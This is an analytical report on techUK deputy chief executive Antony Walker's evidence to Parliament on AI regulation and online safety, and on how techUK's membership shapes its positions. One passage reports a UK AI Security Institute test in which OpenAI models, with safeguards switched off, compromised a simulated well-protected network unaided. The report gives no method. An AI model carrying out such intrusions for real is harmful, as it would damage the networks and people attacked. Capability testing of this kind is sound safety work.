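# Antony Walker of techUK on AI regulation and the UK tech industry

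## Antony Walker, techUK and how the industry gives evidence to Parliament

Antony Walker is deputy chief executive of techUK, the UK technology industry's trade association, and oversees its policy work. Since at least 2018 he has given evidence to MPs and peers on how the state should regulate online platforms, data and artificial intelligence (AI). On AI he favours what he calls a federated approach, in which many existing regulators share the work rather than a single new AI regulator taking it over. He represents companies that the rules would bind, so how much weight his evidence deserves depends partly on who those companies are and how they reach a common view.

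### From broadband policy to techUK

Walker took a history degree at Aberdeen and a master's at the Institute of European Studies in Leuven, Belgium, according to *Antony Walker*, a biography from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, where he held a policy fellowship. He then worked in Brussels for six years, following and writing about telecoms for the American Chamber of Commerce and doing consultancy for the European Commission on social affairs and the environment.

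In 2001 he moved to the Broadband Stakeholder Group (BSG), which the UK government created to advise it on broadband strategy. Walker helped set it up, became its chief executive and wrote several major reports to government. He also led the drafting of the Open Internet Code of Practice, a voluntary code on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not unfairly favour or block particular traffic. The code was an early case of Walker addressing a regulatory question through an agreement among companies rather than a statute.

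In this area of British policy, advising the government and lobbying it are closely linked, though they are formally different jobs. The BSG is now called the Digital Connectivity Forum. In its membership brochure, techUK (2026) lists the forum among its affiliated bodies and describes it as the government's "primary advisory group" on connectivity.

Walker left the BSG in July 2012 for the trade association Intellect and led its conversion into techUK, which launched in November 2013. techUK later announced that he had joined the Digital Inclusion Action Committee, which advises the government on people who lack internet access or digital skills.

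techUK's staff page, *Our Team*, still listed him as deputy CEO on 1 December 2026. *Digital Ethics Summit 2026*, techUK's advance programme for a conference the next day, gives him the same title and says he is due to give the opening remarks.

### Who belongs to techUK and who pays for it

techUK had 1,142 members at the end of 2025, 63% of them small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), according to its *Annual Report and Financial Statements*. Any company that provides a digital product or service can be a full member. Law firms, consultancies and others with an interest in the sector can join as affiliates.

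Subscriptions from members supplied £9.03 million of techUK's £11.25 million turnover in 2025, or about 80%. Training, conferences and events brought in another £1.53 million and project work £0.69 million. Government bodies paid for £72,166 of the project work, well under 1% of turnover, so techUK does not depend on the state for its income. The annual report lists the loss of subscriptions first among the risks to the business. Subscriptions average about £7,900 per member, but the accounts do not split them by size of member, so the share that comes from the largest firms is unclear.

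In its brochure, techUK lists advocacy for "regulatory solutions and policy that help our members to compete and grow" among the benefits members pay for, and says that taking part can reduce their risk and costs. In its annual report, techUK similarly measures its success by changes in regulation. It takes credit for a government commitment to change how regulators apply the Growth Duty, which obliges them to consider economic growth. It also says that its recommendations enabled the launch of the AI Growth Lab, a government scheme for trying out AI products under temporarily relaxed rules.

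None of this is improper, since a trade association exists to advance its members' interests. But when a techUK witness recommends light or flexible regulation, the recommendation matches the interests that members pay techUK to advance. The argument may still be right, though it needs support beyond the witness's standing.

### How techUK settles a common position

Power formally lies with the Main Board, which techUK's rules for the board call the "ultimate decision-making body". It sets major public policy priorities and the structure and level of fees. The articles of association (techUK, 2021) allow up to ten directors from small and medium-sized members, whom the full members elect if there are more nominees than vacancies. A nominations committee proposes up to 24 others, and a general meeting has to ratify both groups. SMEs make up nearly two thirds of the membership, but less than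 a third of those 34 seats are reserved for them, although the nominations committee can also propose people from small firms. Members can also instruct the directors by special resolution. Directors cannot vote at board meetings if their company is a month or more behind with money it owes techUK.

techUK's *Our Board* gives an idea of the mix in December 2026: executives from Samsung, SAP, Adobe, BAE Systems, Accenture and Visa sit beside the heads of much smaller businesses. Eight directors joined in July 2026, and techUK (2026) named their employers as Adobe, HP, Sage, Deloitte, the London Stock Exchange Group and three less familiar firms, Platform Markets Group, BetterGov and Circularity First. Walker is not a director. He is a senior employee who speaks for positions that the members have a hand in making.

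The board meets only quarterly, and most of the detailed work happens below it. techUK runs 24 programmes on subjects from data centres to defence, plus one for SMEs. Each programme has a council led by members, and more than 70 working groups feed into the councils. Under the rules of the council for the UK's nations and regions, techUK's staff start on an outline only when at least ten council members have said they are willing to take part. Spending members' funds requires a high level of consensus, while policy positions need "a lower level of consensus". Other councils may work differently, but under these rules staff and the members who choose to take part develop a techUK position without a ballot of all 1,142 member companies.

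It therefore matters which members choose to take part. In 2020 techUK's members elected a committee on data analytics and AI, whose tasks included giving feedback on the association's replies to government consultations. According to techUK's announcement, the chair came from Vodafone and the vice-chair from the accountancy firm PwC, and the members included Microsoft's UK government affairs manager. The climate council that techUK announced in 2023 included staff from Google and Microsoft. A company with a full-time government affairs team can send someone to every meeting of this kind, which a firm of twelve people usually cannot do.

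### Why the mix of members is an interest to declare

Large AI companies and small technology firms often both want clear rules and regulators who understand the products, but their interests can also conflict. If Parliament placed safety duties on the developers of foundation models, the large AI models that other companies adapt for many purposes, Google would bear the cost of compliance. A small firm building a product on Google's model might benefit, because it would learn more about what it was buying and might face less liability when the model failed. If Parliament instead placed the duties on whoever deploys the model, more of the burden would fall on the small firm. An association with both companies as subscribers therefore has a reason to avoid pressing hard for either arrangement.

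techUK has already been in this position with cloud computing. When the communications regulator Ofcom studied competition in the cloud market, where Amazon and Microsoft are the largest suppliers, techUK replied on behalf of a membership that "represents all aspects of cloud computing". It stressed the positive effect of cloud computing on competition in the UK's tech sector. Cloud computing may have that effect, but a small rival of the big suppliers, or a customer struggling to switch between them, would probably have started with a different point.

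In techUK's defence, most small firms have no lobbyist, and without it MPs would hear even more from the giants and less from everyone else. A position that Microsoft and a small software company can both accept has also had to satisfy more than one kind of firm, unlike Microsoft's own submission. But a committee sees only the agreed position, not which members objected or what the staff left out to get agreement, and a witness from techUK can seldom volunteer this information.

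### The ways of giving evidence

Industry can reach policymakers at several stages, and the setting affects what a statement is worth.

A white paper is a government document that sets out proposed policy, often before any legislation. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the AI white paper of March 2023, proposed five principles for existing regulators to apply. Companies and associations send written responses to a white paper to the government department, not to Parliament.

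A parliamentary select committee consists of MPs or peers from several parties, who choose their own subjects, invite written evidence and question witnesses, normally in public. Parliament publishes a transcript, the committee publishes a report, and the government is expected to reply. The transcript is the best kind of source for what Walker thinks, because members can interrupt him, press him for an example or put the opposing case.

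An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) can look similar but has much less authority. It is an informal group of MPs and peers who share an interest, and outside organisations often run or pay for its secretariat. It cannot summon witnesses, and the government does not have to respond to its reports. Speakers at its meetings tend to give short prepared talks and face lighter questioning.

A public bill committee is a temporary Commons committee set up for a single bill. Its members may hear witnesses before they go through the text clause by clause, and they can amend it. Evidence at this stage is about wording more than principle. techUK's February 2026 briefing on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is an example of the comments a bill attracts. techUK (2026) welcomed the aim but complained that the draft left "substantial detail to secondary legislation and guidance", meaning rules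 that ministers and regulators would write later.

Most of techUK's contact with the state leaves no transcript. techUK counted 47 engagements with ministers in 2025, 80 with MPs, peers and other political figures, and 283 meetings with civil servants. Walker's committee appearances are a small and unusually visible part of that activity.

### Walker's appearances

Five occasions supply most of the evidence for his views:

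- **22 May 2018:** House of Lords Communications Committee, a select committee of peers.
- **19 July 2022:** House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, a select committee of MPs.
- **18 April 2023:** House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, the 2018 committee under a newer name.
- **13 June 2023:** APPG on Artificial Intelligence, less than three months after the AI white paper.
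- **4 March 2025:** House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, a select committee of MPs.

The list is incomplete. UK Parliament's *Antony Walker*, an index page for him as a witness, has four transcripts, dated 14 July 2020, 18 January 2021, 21 April 2022 and 2 May 2023. These look like publication dates rather than hearing dates, since the last falls two weeks after the Lords session of 18 April 2023 and probably refers to it. The other three fill part of the four-year gap between the first two hearings on the list. The index does not name the committee or subject for any of them, so they cannot yet be used as evidence of Walker's views.

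The index also has no entry for the hearings of May 2018, July 2022 or March 2025, but the records are untidy, so this is only weak evidence against them. UK Parliament's *techUK*, the equivalent page for the association, has 22 job titles, including "Deputy CEO", "Deputy Chief Executive" and "Deputy Chief Executive Officer", which are evidently the same post. Another page, UK Parliament's *Deputy Chief Executive Officer*, has two more transcripts, dated 14 October 2020 and 19 December 2025. Walker was deputy chief executive on both dates and may well have been the witness, but this report does not count them among his appearances because the page doesn't include the witness's name.

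### Whose view is it?

The 22 job titles also show that techUK sends many different people to Parliament. Another director, Sue Daley, oversees the programme that includes its AI work. The transcripts that identify techUK's witnesses at the main parliamentary inquiries into AI governance in 2023 name Katherine Holden and Neil Ross, not Walker. Walker oversees the association's policy work and presumably agreed with much of what they told the committees, but their answers were their own, because witnesses choose what to emphasise, make concessions and sometimes go beyond the agreed line.

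This report therefore attributes to Walker only what he said or signed, and attributes evidence that Holden, Ross or another colleague gave to a committee to that colleague. It attributes briefings and consultation responses without a named author to techUK. Where only techUK's position is on record, Walker's own opinion remains unknown, even if it seems easy to guess.

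## AI: shared regulation, foundation models and frontier risks

Walker set out his views on regulating AI when he spoke to the APPG on Artificial Intelligence on 13 June 2023. ChatGPT was about six months old, and the government's consultation on its AI white paper had eight days left. *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023), a brief from Big Innovation Centre, the group's secretariat, includes his statement and those of five other speakers, some of whom doubted that the white paper would work.

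### What the white paper proposed

The government gave existing regulators five broad principles. AI systems should be safe, secure and robust. They should be fair, and as transparent and explainable as their use requires. Someone should be accountable for governing them, and people should be able to contest the systems' decisions and obtain redress.

Fran Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, gave the APPG the example of a lender that uses AI to assess loan applications. Bennett said the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) should make sure that the system is robust, fair and transparent, and that applicants can contest its decisions.

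The white paper also proposed a central function inside government. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, described this function to peers in October 2023, in a session transcribed in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). He said it would build up regulators' skills and co-ordinate their work, so that they interpreted the principles in similar ways, did not regulate the same risk twice, and did not ignore a risk because each assumed another body was handling it.

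Ostmann also explained that the choice was between existing regulators and a new one. The policy is commonly described as a choice between sector regulators and economy-wide ones, but some existing regulators already cover the whole economy, such as the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) for competition and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for data protection.

### Walker's case for many regulators

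Walker argued that because AI is general-purpose, people will use it almost everywhere, so its risks will arise in many sectors and "a wide variety" of organisations and regulators will have to deal with them. He concluded that the federated approach was "certainly right". He also called AI "highly dynamic" and said that any rules written today would soon need changing, so he wanted government to be "agile and fleet of foot" and to revise its policy as it went along.

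The argument that AI needs many regulators because it is used so widely is persuasive. Ostmann pointed out that a language model writing poetry carries different risks from the same model recommending medical treatment. A single AI regulator would need to understand medicine, lending and much else, and would duplicate expertise that the state already pays for.

Rapid change supports Walker's conclusion less strongly. It is a reason to prefer rules that officials can revise easily, but one new regulator could also revise its guidance, perhaps faster than dozens of separate bodies. The need for many regulators also does not show that they are enough, since Walker's premises are compatible with a federated system that has a strong regulator at its centre.

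His colleague Katherine Holden, who led techUK's work on AI, told the Lords committee in October 2023 that regulators are well placed to find the gaps because they know the rules in their own fields and how firms there use the technology. She described the FCA, the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom as particularly advanced. But she said the UK has more than 95 regulators and admitted that some "have not even thought about AI". Her argument is therefore strong for those four but fairly weak for many of the others.

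Holden also wanted one definition of high-risk AI for all regulators, since conflicting definitions would confuse companies. So even in techUK's view, some decisions have to be made centrally.

### Five things government could do quickly

Walker thought that confidence in the white paper was shaky, partly because it had appeared just as the public discovered generative AI. He proposed five steps to restore it:

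1. **Separate the risks by timescale,** so that immediate problems and distant ones do not get mixed up.
2. **Release money** for regulators and for the central function.
3. **Define the roles of the main bodies.** He named the AI Council, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new team with an initial £100 million.
4. **Turn the principles into practice** by working with regulators, since the law already defines some of the principles well and others poorly.
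5. **Bring academia and civil society into the international summit** that the prime minister had just announced. A meeting of governments and industry alone would lack the expertise to make "real progress".

The last item is to Walker's credit, because trade associations do not usually ask ministers to invite more of their critics. But the list as a whole is modest. It consists of money, job descriptions, guidance and meetings, and would place no new legal duty on technology companies.

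Walker had described the central function as sitting "within Government" and added "who knows what that might turn into". Holden later went further, telling peers that techUK's members wanted it to be "meaningfully independent" of ministers and to report almost directly to Parliament, so that an election or a reshuffle could not divert it. She accepted that this would take more money and parliamentary time. When a peer asked for a figure, she agreed that tens of millions of pounds was about right.

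### The job interview problem

Bennett's main example against the white paper was recruitment. Suppose an employer uses AI to sort candidates for interview and it wrongly rejects someone. No regulator is specifically responsible for recruitment, so nobody has the job of checking that the system is safe, fair or robust. The candidate may be able to rely on equality law or data protection law, which apply across the economy, but Bennett said both were weakly enforced and a bill then before Parliament would weaken the protections on automated decisions.

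Roger Taylor, an adviser to the consultancy Accenture, told the same meeting that the white paper suggested joint guidance on recruitment from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the ICO and others. He thought the paper badly underestimated how hard it would be to say what fairness requires.

Walker's proposals do not solve Bennett's problem of areas without a regulator, because extra funding and advice on applying the principles only help regulators that already exist. Holden did want the central function to look for issues that "fall through the gaps", but finding the gaps would not give it the power to fill them. Bennett's colleague Michael Birtwistle told the Lords committee that regulators cannot act outside their legal remits, so somebody has to refer the gaps back to ministers. He added benefits and tax administration to the list of areas without a regulator.

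A related dispute concerned regulators' powers. Bennett said that many regulators could not make a company open its AI system for a technical audit. Holden, after consulting techUK's members, told peers that many regulators already had enough powers over large language models and that capacity was the greater worry. Birtwistle replied that this was true of perhaps five or six regulators, mostly digital ones, and that dozens of others lagged behind. Birtwistle's argument is stronger, because Holden's examples came from the same few regulators.

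### Unclear principles and unequal firms

Taylor's objection is harder for a business lobby to dismiss, because it is about costs to business. He agreed with the white paper's aims, principles and reliance on sector regulators, but did not think it was "a credible plan". He argued that regulation works when people know what is allowed. A company told to be "fair" or "transparent" doesn't know how much is enough, and technical standards only specify what to measure, not whether a regulator will accept the result. The company therefore spends money on compliance without gaining certainty. Careful companies hold back while careless ones carry on, so a vague rule can leave the public worse off than no new rule. Taylor, who called the proposal "worse than useless", expected under-funded regulators to add to the problem.

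Two of Walker's steps, funding the regulators and putting the principles into practice, address this objection directly but only in part, because he did not say who would decide borderline cases or how. Taylor, by contrast, suggested that government could press companies to agree a first set of rules among themselves, for example on how to evaluate language models. This resembles the voluntary code on net neutrality that Walker had led years earlier, but Walker did not propose anything like it for AI.

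David Leslie, director of ethics and responsible innovation research at the Alan Turing Institute, objected that the white paper treated five different principles as if they were alike. Regulators can draw on the Equality Act and the Human Rights Act to enforce fairness, and on many statutes to enforce safety, but transparency, accountability and redress have no comparable basis in law. Walker had noticed the same unevenness, which was why he wanted government to talk to regulators, though talks would not give them statutes to enforce. Leslie wanted legislation to fill the gaps, which Walker did not ask for.

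Leslie also complained that the white paper treated the private sector as a single block. A few large companies control the data, computing power and software that smaller firms depend on, and he thought these companies should face stricter rules, including legal responsibility for what their base models produce. None of Walker's five steps distinguishes between large and small firms. techUK has members of both kinds, so Walker may have found it hard to side with Leslie even if he privately agreed.

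Sulabh Soral of Deloitte, which also sponsored the APPG, supported the white paper's focus on how people use AI and feared that hard regulation would favour the biggest companies. But he passed on a warning from Deloitte's risk advisers that regulators with different remits and targets would not manage to co-ordinate unless the law required them to.

### Foundation models and the demand for harder rules

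Walker said that everybody kept coming back to whether there wasn't a role for "more fundamental harder regulation at the heart" of the AI ecosystem, to deal with the challenges that foundation models raise. He said the white paper was "behind the debate already" on this question.

Walker attributed the question to other people and never answered it, so his remarks do not amount to support for binding rules on AI developers. He did concede that the white paper had no adequate response and would need "quite a lot of iteration". He did not argue against harder rules either, though he could easily have done so in front of that audience. The fairest reading is that he reported the demand, took it seriously and left techUK uncommitted.

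The concession matters because foundation models expose a structural weakness in the federated approach. Ostmann explained that the FCA generally has authority over a bank that uses a customer service chatbot, but not over the company that built the underlying model. The bank remains responsible for the chatbot but may be unable to find out how the developer trained the model. Birtwistle said that the medicines regulator, the MHRA, can insist that a model does not discriminate when it is part of a medical device, but cannot make the developer correct the same fault for the model's other users.

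Holden wanted a central review first, to establish which risks were really new and how far existing regulation covered them, and she warned against a "knee-jerk response" on new powers. She cited the ICO's preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over its AI chatbot as evidence that current powers worked. But Snap was the company offering the chatbot to the public, so the case is weak evidence that regulators can deal with a fault in a model that hundreds of companies share.

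Asking for a review was reasonable in 2023. It also suited techUK's members, because it put off the question of which of them should take on the new duties.

### Sorting the risks by timescale

Walker's first step was for government to set out the short-term, medium-term and long-term challenges separately. This affects which dangers government deals with now. He complained of "incredibly confused debates" that mixed up deepfakes and biased data sets with long-term existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. He described the long-term challenges as "potentially hypothetical, but incredibly serious".

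Walker wanted people to think about the groups of risks differently, but he did not dismiss existential risk or say that it could wait. The view was not limited to industry. A month later, according to the European Scrutiny Committee's *Regulating after Brexit* (2023), Birtwistle told MPs that "Terminator-type scenarios" were long-term risks that needed attention, "but we have time to address them".

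There is a good case for sorting AI risks to some extent, because different risks need different remedies. Rules on labelling deepfakes will not keep an advanced AI system under control, and a laboratory that tests such systems will not help someone whom a biased algorithm has refused a job. But a hypothetical danger is not necessarily a long-term one, since something nobody has yet observed may still be close. A danger that is ten years away may also need work now if the institutions to deal with it take years to build. Birtwistle himself warned peers that a bill published the next day would probably take months, if not years, to come into force.

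A recent test shows how quickly the sorting can go out of date. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier AI, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network used to measure hacking ability. This one imitated a well-protected company network with no deliberately planted way in, and the two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run. They took five hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

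The conditions favoured the models, because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A real attack would be harder, and a successful one would still fall far short of causing human extinction. But an official following Walker's advice in June 2023 would probably have classed unaided AI attacks on well-protected networks as a medium-term or long-term risk. They now belong among the immediate risks, and most of the change came within eight months.

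So the sorting is useful only if someone keeps redoing it, which fits Walker's view that policy must develop with the technology. It would be safer still to sort risks by what AI systems can already do in tests, rather than by guessing when those systems will become dangerous.

### From Bletchley to the AI Security Institute

The summit Walker had welcomed took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two weeks earlier, Holden told peers that global standards were "fundamental". She compared AI with climate change, where one country's efforts achieve little if others do the opposite. She also raised deepfakes and misinformation, which had come up repeatedly at a round table that morning, and thought further measures were probably needed before the next general election.

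techUK has said little on record about company safety commitments. Birtwistle told the same session that governments had to secure "meaningful, detailed commitments from industry" at the summit, and that these should later form the basis of a legal framework. Holden spoke straight after he called for detailed commitments and said she agreed with everything he had said. Her remark is only weak evidence that she supported such commitments, because she went on to defend the white paper's flexibility and criticise the EU for having to rework its AI legislation when generative AI appeared.

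The Foundation Model Taskforce, one of the bodies whose roles Walker wanted government to define, became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Walker gave his evidence to the APPG before all of this, and his opinion of the institute, its new name and the companies' commitments is unknown. techUK supports the institute's work, but that doesn't show what the association thought of the new name.

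### The law that has not arrived

Labour promised before the 2024 election to put binding rules on the companies developing the most powerful AI models. As of December 2026, there is still no such law. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI. The committee praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator. The institute depends on companies' voluntary co-operation, so it is not guaranteed to see a model before release or hear about incidents. The ten gaps the committee listed included the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models, of compulsory incident reporting and of any power to halt a deployment.

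The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the committee's chair in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By early December, ministers wanted an international agreement before any dedicated domestic law, and hoped to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to secure that agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

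Speaking on the BBC on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law. According to Constantin, Reynolds argued that no country could pass such a law alone, and that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it tried. He also opposed legally requiring independent testing of models before release. Officials fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

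Reynolds also said that Britain relies on sector-based oversight (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026). The federated approach has therefore survived a change of government, but Walker argued for it from the nature of the technology, whereas Reynolds argued from Britain's weak bargaining position. If Reynolds's argument is right, it counts against strict British rules whether one regulator enforces them or ninety-five do.

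Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government tabled a clause in October for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The clause would let ministers choose when to test rather than require every model to be tested before release, so it does not strictly contradict Reynolds. However, it would go some way towards the access powers that the MPs found missing.

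Other parliamentarians have challenged the federated approach itself. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). That is close to the "harder regulation at the heart" that Walker had heard people asking for three years earlier.

techUK's current position lies somewhere between the committees and the ministers. techUK's *AI & Data*, a policy page that still describes the government as preparing to legislate, does not oppose a law. It gives three priorities: a fair division of liability and responsibility along the chain from developer to user, timely and expert oversight with the involvement of the AI Security Institute, and rules that are proportionate and do not keep new firms out of the market. This is a step beyond Walker's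 evidence of 2023, which did not mention liability. But "fair" does not settle how developers and the firms that use their models should share the liability, and the three priorities do not include compulsory testing or a power to stop a release.

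## Online safety: who decides what is harmful

On 22 May 2018, five years before he spoke about the AI white paper, Walker argued against using one broad remedy for the internet's many problems. He was speaking to the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications, which was considering whether to regulate the internet. Dom Hallas, director of the start-up lobby group Coadec, appeared with him. The committee's transcript, *The internet* (2018), also contains some early remarks on AI.

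### Platform liability and the sledgehammer

Walker told the peers that good regulation "can be enabling", because companies and their customers do business more readily within a clear framework that both trust. He rejected the description of the internet as a wild west. He said legislators had spent more than 20 years making law for the digital world, and that whatever is illegal offline is also illegal online. He complained that public debate mixed up bullying, terrorist content, monopoly and AI, and asked the committee to separate these problems and find a remedy for each. He later made a similar request of ministers, asking them to sort AI risks by timescale.

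He applied this reasoning to platform liability. Under the EU's e-commerce directive, which then applied in Britain, a platform hosting users' posts was not liable for illegal material unless it knew about it. Some politicians wanted to remove this protection so that the largest platforms would take more responsibility. Walker called the idea "a sledgehammer to crack a nut". He said the protection was already narrow, and that removing it could affect the whole digital economy, even an online greeting card company.

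He also warned that heavy rules can protect established firms, because a large platform can absorb compliance costs that would keep a new rival out. Hallas added that the biggest companies would cope best with losing their protection, since they have "armies of lawyers". This argument is sound for duties that cost every company about the same, but not for duties that increase with a company's size. When the chairman raised a tiered system of this kind, Walker gave a lukewarm answer, saying only that small companies hope to grow and should think about unintended harm early.

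Walker thought competition law had the right tools, but he was "not convinced" that the authorities had paid enough attention to companies buying up their competition. He made this criticism even though some of the buyers are members of techUK.

### Illegal images and hateful words

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns for children's rights online, objected that platforms could wait for somebody to report bad material instead of looking for it. Walker said that the largest platforms were now using AI to find illegal or clearly harmful material, and were removing more of it before anybody saw it. He said this worked well for child abuse images and quite a lot of terrorist propaganda.

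Bullying and hate speech were harder, he said, because they are mostly language and their meaning depends on context, which machines were "frankly not good" at judging. He therefore expected platforms to keep needing human moderators alongside AI. He was less sure about small platforms, which could not afford the same systems. However, the big companies were discussing how to share their technology, and the Home Office was working on tools for smaller platforms.

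Child abuse images are easier to deal with than most bullying, partly because the law on them is clear and partly because software can recognise them. In 2018 neither was true of most bullying. Software can now recognise bullying more easily, because today's language models interpret context far better than the software Walker was describing. But somebody still has to decide whether a platform should remove an insult, even if a model interprets it perfectly.

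Walker wanted government to help decide what is harmful. He said of the companies that "it is not their job" to settle disagreements about whether something is harmful. His example was Facebook, which had removed a post to comply with Germany's new hate speech law, but a court then ruled that it had acted improperly. The example gives his argument little support, because Germany already had the kind of law that was supposed to provide certainty.

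### Did he want more law?

Kidron found Walker's position "a little confusing". As she heard it, he asked for specific problems, but when she named one, he said the companies were already dealing with it. She asked whether his members had engaged with the issue. Walker pointed to their transparency reports, extra staff and talks with civil liberties groups, and admitted that some companies had been "a bit slow".

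Hallas had earlier criticised an Australian scheme against cyberbullying for costing about £15 million and receiving only 700 complaints in three years. Kidron replied that society might think the money well spent even if companies did not. On this view, deciding whether a rule is proportionate is a value judgement, and industry has no special authority to make it.

Baroness McIntosh asked Walker whether he wanted more legislation. He said that clarity would help, and recommended the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works with industry and government to get child abuse images taken down. McIntosh replied that the foundation works from established law, and asked whether the law on other harms was deficient. "It is the case," said Walker, adding that the law might struggle too. She then asked who should define harm, if not the government through legislation. He suggested codes, said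 that legislation might be better in some areas, and added, "We have not come that far in our thinking." The chairman told him that he was posing a question, and that the committee was asking him to answer it.

Walker answered about half of what they asked. He admitted that the law had a gap, a real concession from an industry witness, but he did not say which harms needed a statute and which could be left to a code. A definition of harm written by the platforms' own trade association would have had little credibility, but he could have chosen between a statute and a code without writing one. His own example also supported McIntosh's position, since the voluntary co-operation he admired depended on a clear criminal law.

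The House of Lords Select Committee on Communications, in *Regulating in a digital world* (2019), agreed with him that the internet is not a lawless wild west, but its remedy went much further than his. It found that self-regulation by platforms "is failing" and that the e-commerce directive was no longer adequate for online harms. It recommended a statutory duty of care, enforced by Ofcom, and a new Digital Authority to co-ordinate more than a dozen regulators whose work overlapped and left gaps. Critics later found the same overlaps and gaps in the federated approach to AI.

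### Explaining what an algorithm decided

Lord Allen asked how platforms could be more open about their algorithms. Walker thought it "entirely reasonable" that people should be able to find out why an algorithm had made a sensitive decision affecting their lives. He said the GDPR, the EU data protection law that took effect three days later, already included a right to an explanation, but that nobody knew how much it required. A company might have to give only its main reasons, or it might have to open the algorithm to full examination. A short statement of reasons might satisfy somebody whose loan application had failed. Walker also had in mind accidents involving autonomous machines, after which investigators would need much more.

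He called it a misconception that every AI system is a black box. He said most machine learning could be made reasonably transparent, although this might be harder for deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of learned calculations. He expected researchers to make progress.

This reassurance is much less convincing now. The language models behind today's chatbots are deep neural networks, so the systems Walker treated as the hard exception are now the ones most people use. He was right that explanations would become "essential" as AI spread, but he did not say whether a company should be allowed to use a system for sensitive decisions before anyone could explain it.

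### From the white paper to the Online Safety Bill

Within a year, techUK answered McIntosh more firmly than Walker had. When the government published its Online Harms White Paper in April 2019, techUK's head of policy, Vinous Ali, called for "clear legal definitions" of harm (techUK, 2019). Ali thought the proposed duty of care was less simple than it sounded, and described making directors liable as heavy-handed.

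The main dispute over the draft Online Safety Bill concerned "legal but harmful" material, such as abuse that falls short of a crime. In December 2021 a joint committee of MPs and peers proposed a single test for the content and activity the law would regulate. It also wanted to abolish the draft's categories of company and base each company's duties on its risk profile, according to techUK's *Joint Committee Report on Draft Online Safety Bill* (2021). In techUK's *Recommendations by parliamentarians could significantly improve the draft Online Safety Bill*, Walker said that the single test "deserves serious consideration" and welcomed the proposal to limit ministers' powers over Ofcom. But he feared that the proposals together could force companies to monitor all their users, that Ofcom would be overburdened if it took on fraud, and that strict age checks would shut young people out of services.

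Walker said that the Bill had to be "crystal clear" for the 24,000 companies that the government estimated were in scope. He used the figure again when the Bill was introduced in 2022, asking in techUK's *Online Safety Bill introduced in Parliament* whether so many companies and their regulator could make "quick and effective decisions". The figure shows that the law reaches far beyond Facebook, but it also makes the burden sound heavier than it was, because the Bill reserved its most demanding duties for a much smaller group.

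In May 2022 Walker's colleague Lulu Freemont asked the public bill committee to define harmful content, or at least categories of it, in primary legislation. According to Hansard's *Online Safety Bill (First sitting)* (2022), she said that small firms without lawyers needed definitions to work from. Adam Hildreth of the online safety company Crisp warned the same session that if Parliament listed exact types of content, somebody would "work out a way around it tomorrow". He preferred to make companies assess their risks. He also pointed out that a firm with little revenue can have millions of users, which weakens the case for regulating it lightly.

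The Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, makes companies assess risks and lists kinds of content that are harmful to children, including the bullying and hate that Walker had found hard to define. For adults, ministers dropped the duties on legal but harmful content. The largest platforms instead have to apply their own terms consistently and give users tools to filter what they see, so for much legal content the company still decides what to allow.

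### Managers, categories and encryption

techUK's objections became sharper as MPs and peers strengthened the Bill. In January 2023 backbenchers proposed New Clause 2, which would have made senior managers criminally liable if their companies broke child safety duties. techUK (2023) replied that the Bill already had teeth, in the form of fines of up to 10% of global turnover and criminal liability for managers whose companies withheld information from Ofcom. It warned that managers doing their best could face prosecution, that companies would base their executives elsewhere, and that nervous firms would remove too much content. It also complained that the clause had no "specific escalation process".

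The children's charity NSPCC supported the amendment, as did dozens of Conservative MPs, and within days ministers promised a narrower offence of their own. Under the Act, a company commits an offence if it fails without reasonable excuse to comply with certain Ofcom decisions on protecting children. Officers who consented to the failure, or whose neglect caused it, can go to prison. techUK lost the argument over whether such an offence should exist, but it got the escalation step, because Ofcom has to make a formal decision before a company can commit the offence.

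techUK feared that new thresholds in the late amendments would put many of the 25,000 companies then thought to be in scope into Category 1, which carries the most duties, even if they posed little risk. This has not happened. To fall into Category 1, a service needs more than 34 million monthly UK users and a system that recommends content, or more than 7 million users with a recommender and further features, according to LexBlog's *UK Online Safety Update* (2026). Ofcom had told MPs in 2022 that it doubted whether categories based purely on risk would be workable, and user numbers are certainly easier to check than risk.

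The association had stronger objections to Ofcom's technical powers. It opposed letting Ofcom remotely view tests that used live user data, and a power that could force companies to break encryption. The minister, Chris Philp, had told the bill committee that the legislation was "tech agnostic", setting objectives and leaving the method open. But the final Act lets Ofcom require companies to use accredited technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages. Ministers said Ofcom would use this power only where it was technically feasible, but the power remains in the Act.

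### Children online in 2026

By 2026 ministers were consulting on a minimum age of 16 for social media. Walker opposed "blanket service bans" in techUK's press release *Blanket social media bans will push children to less moderated platforms* (14 May 2026). He wanted the government to strengthen the Online Safety Act rather than bypass it.

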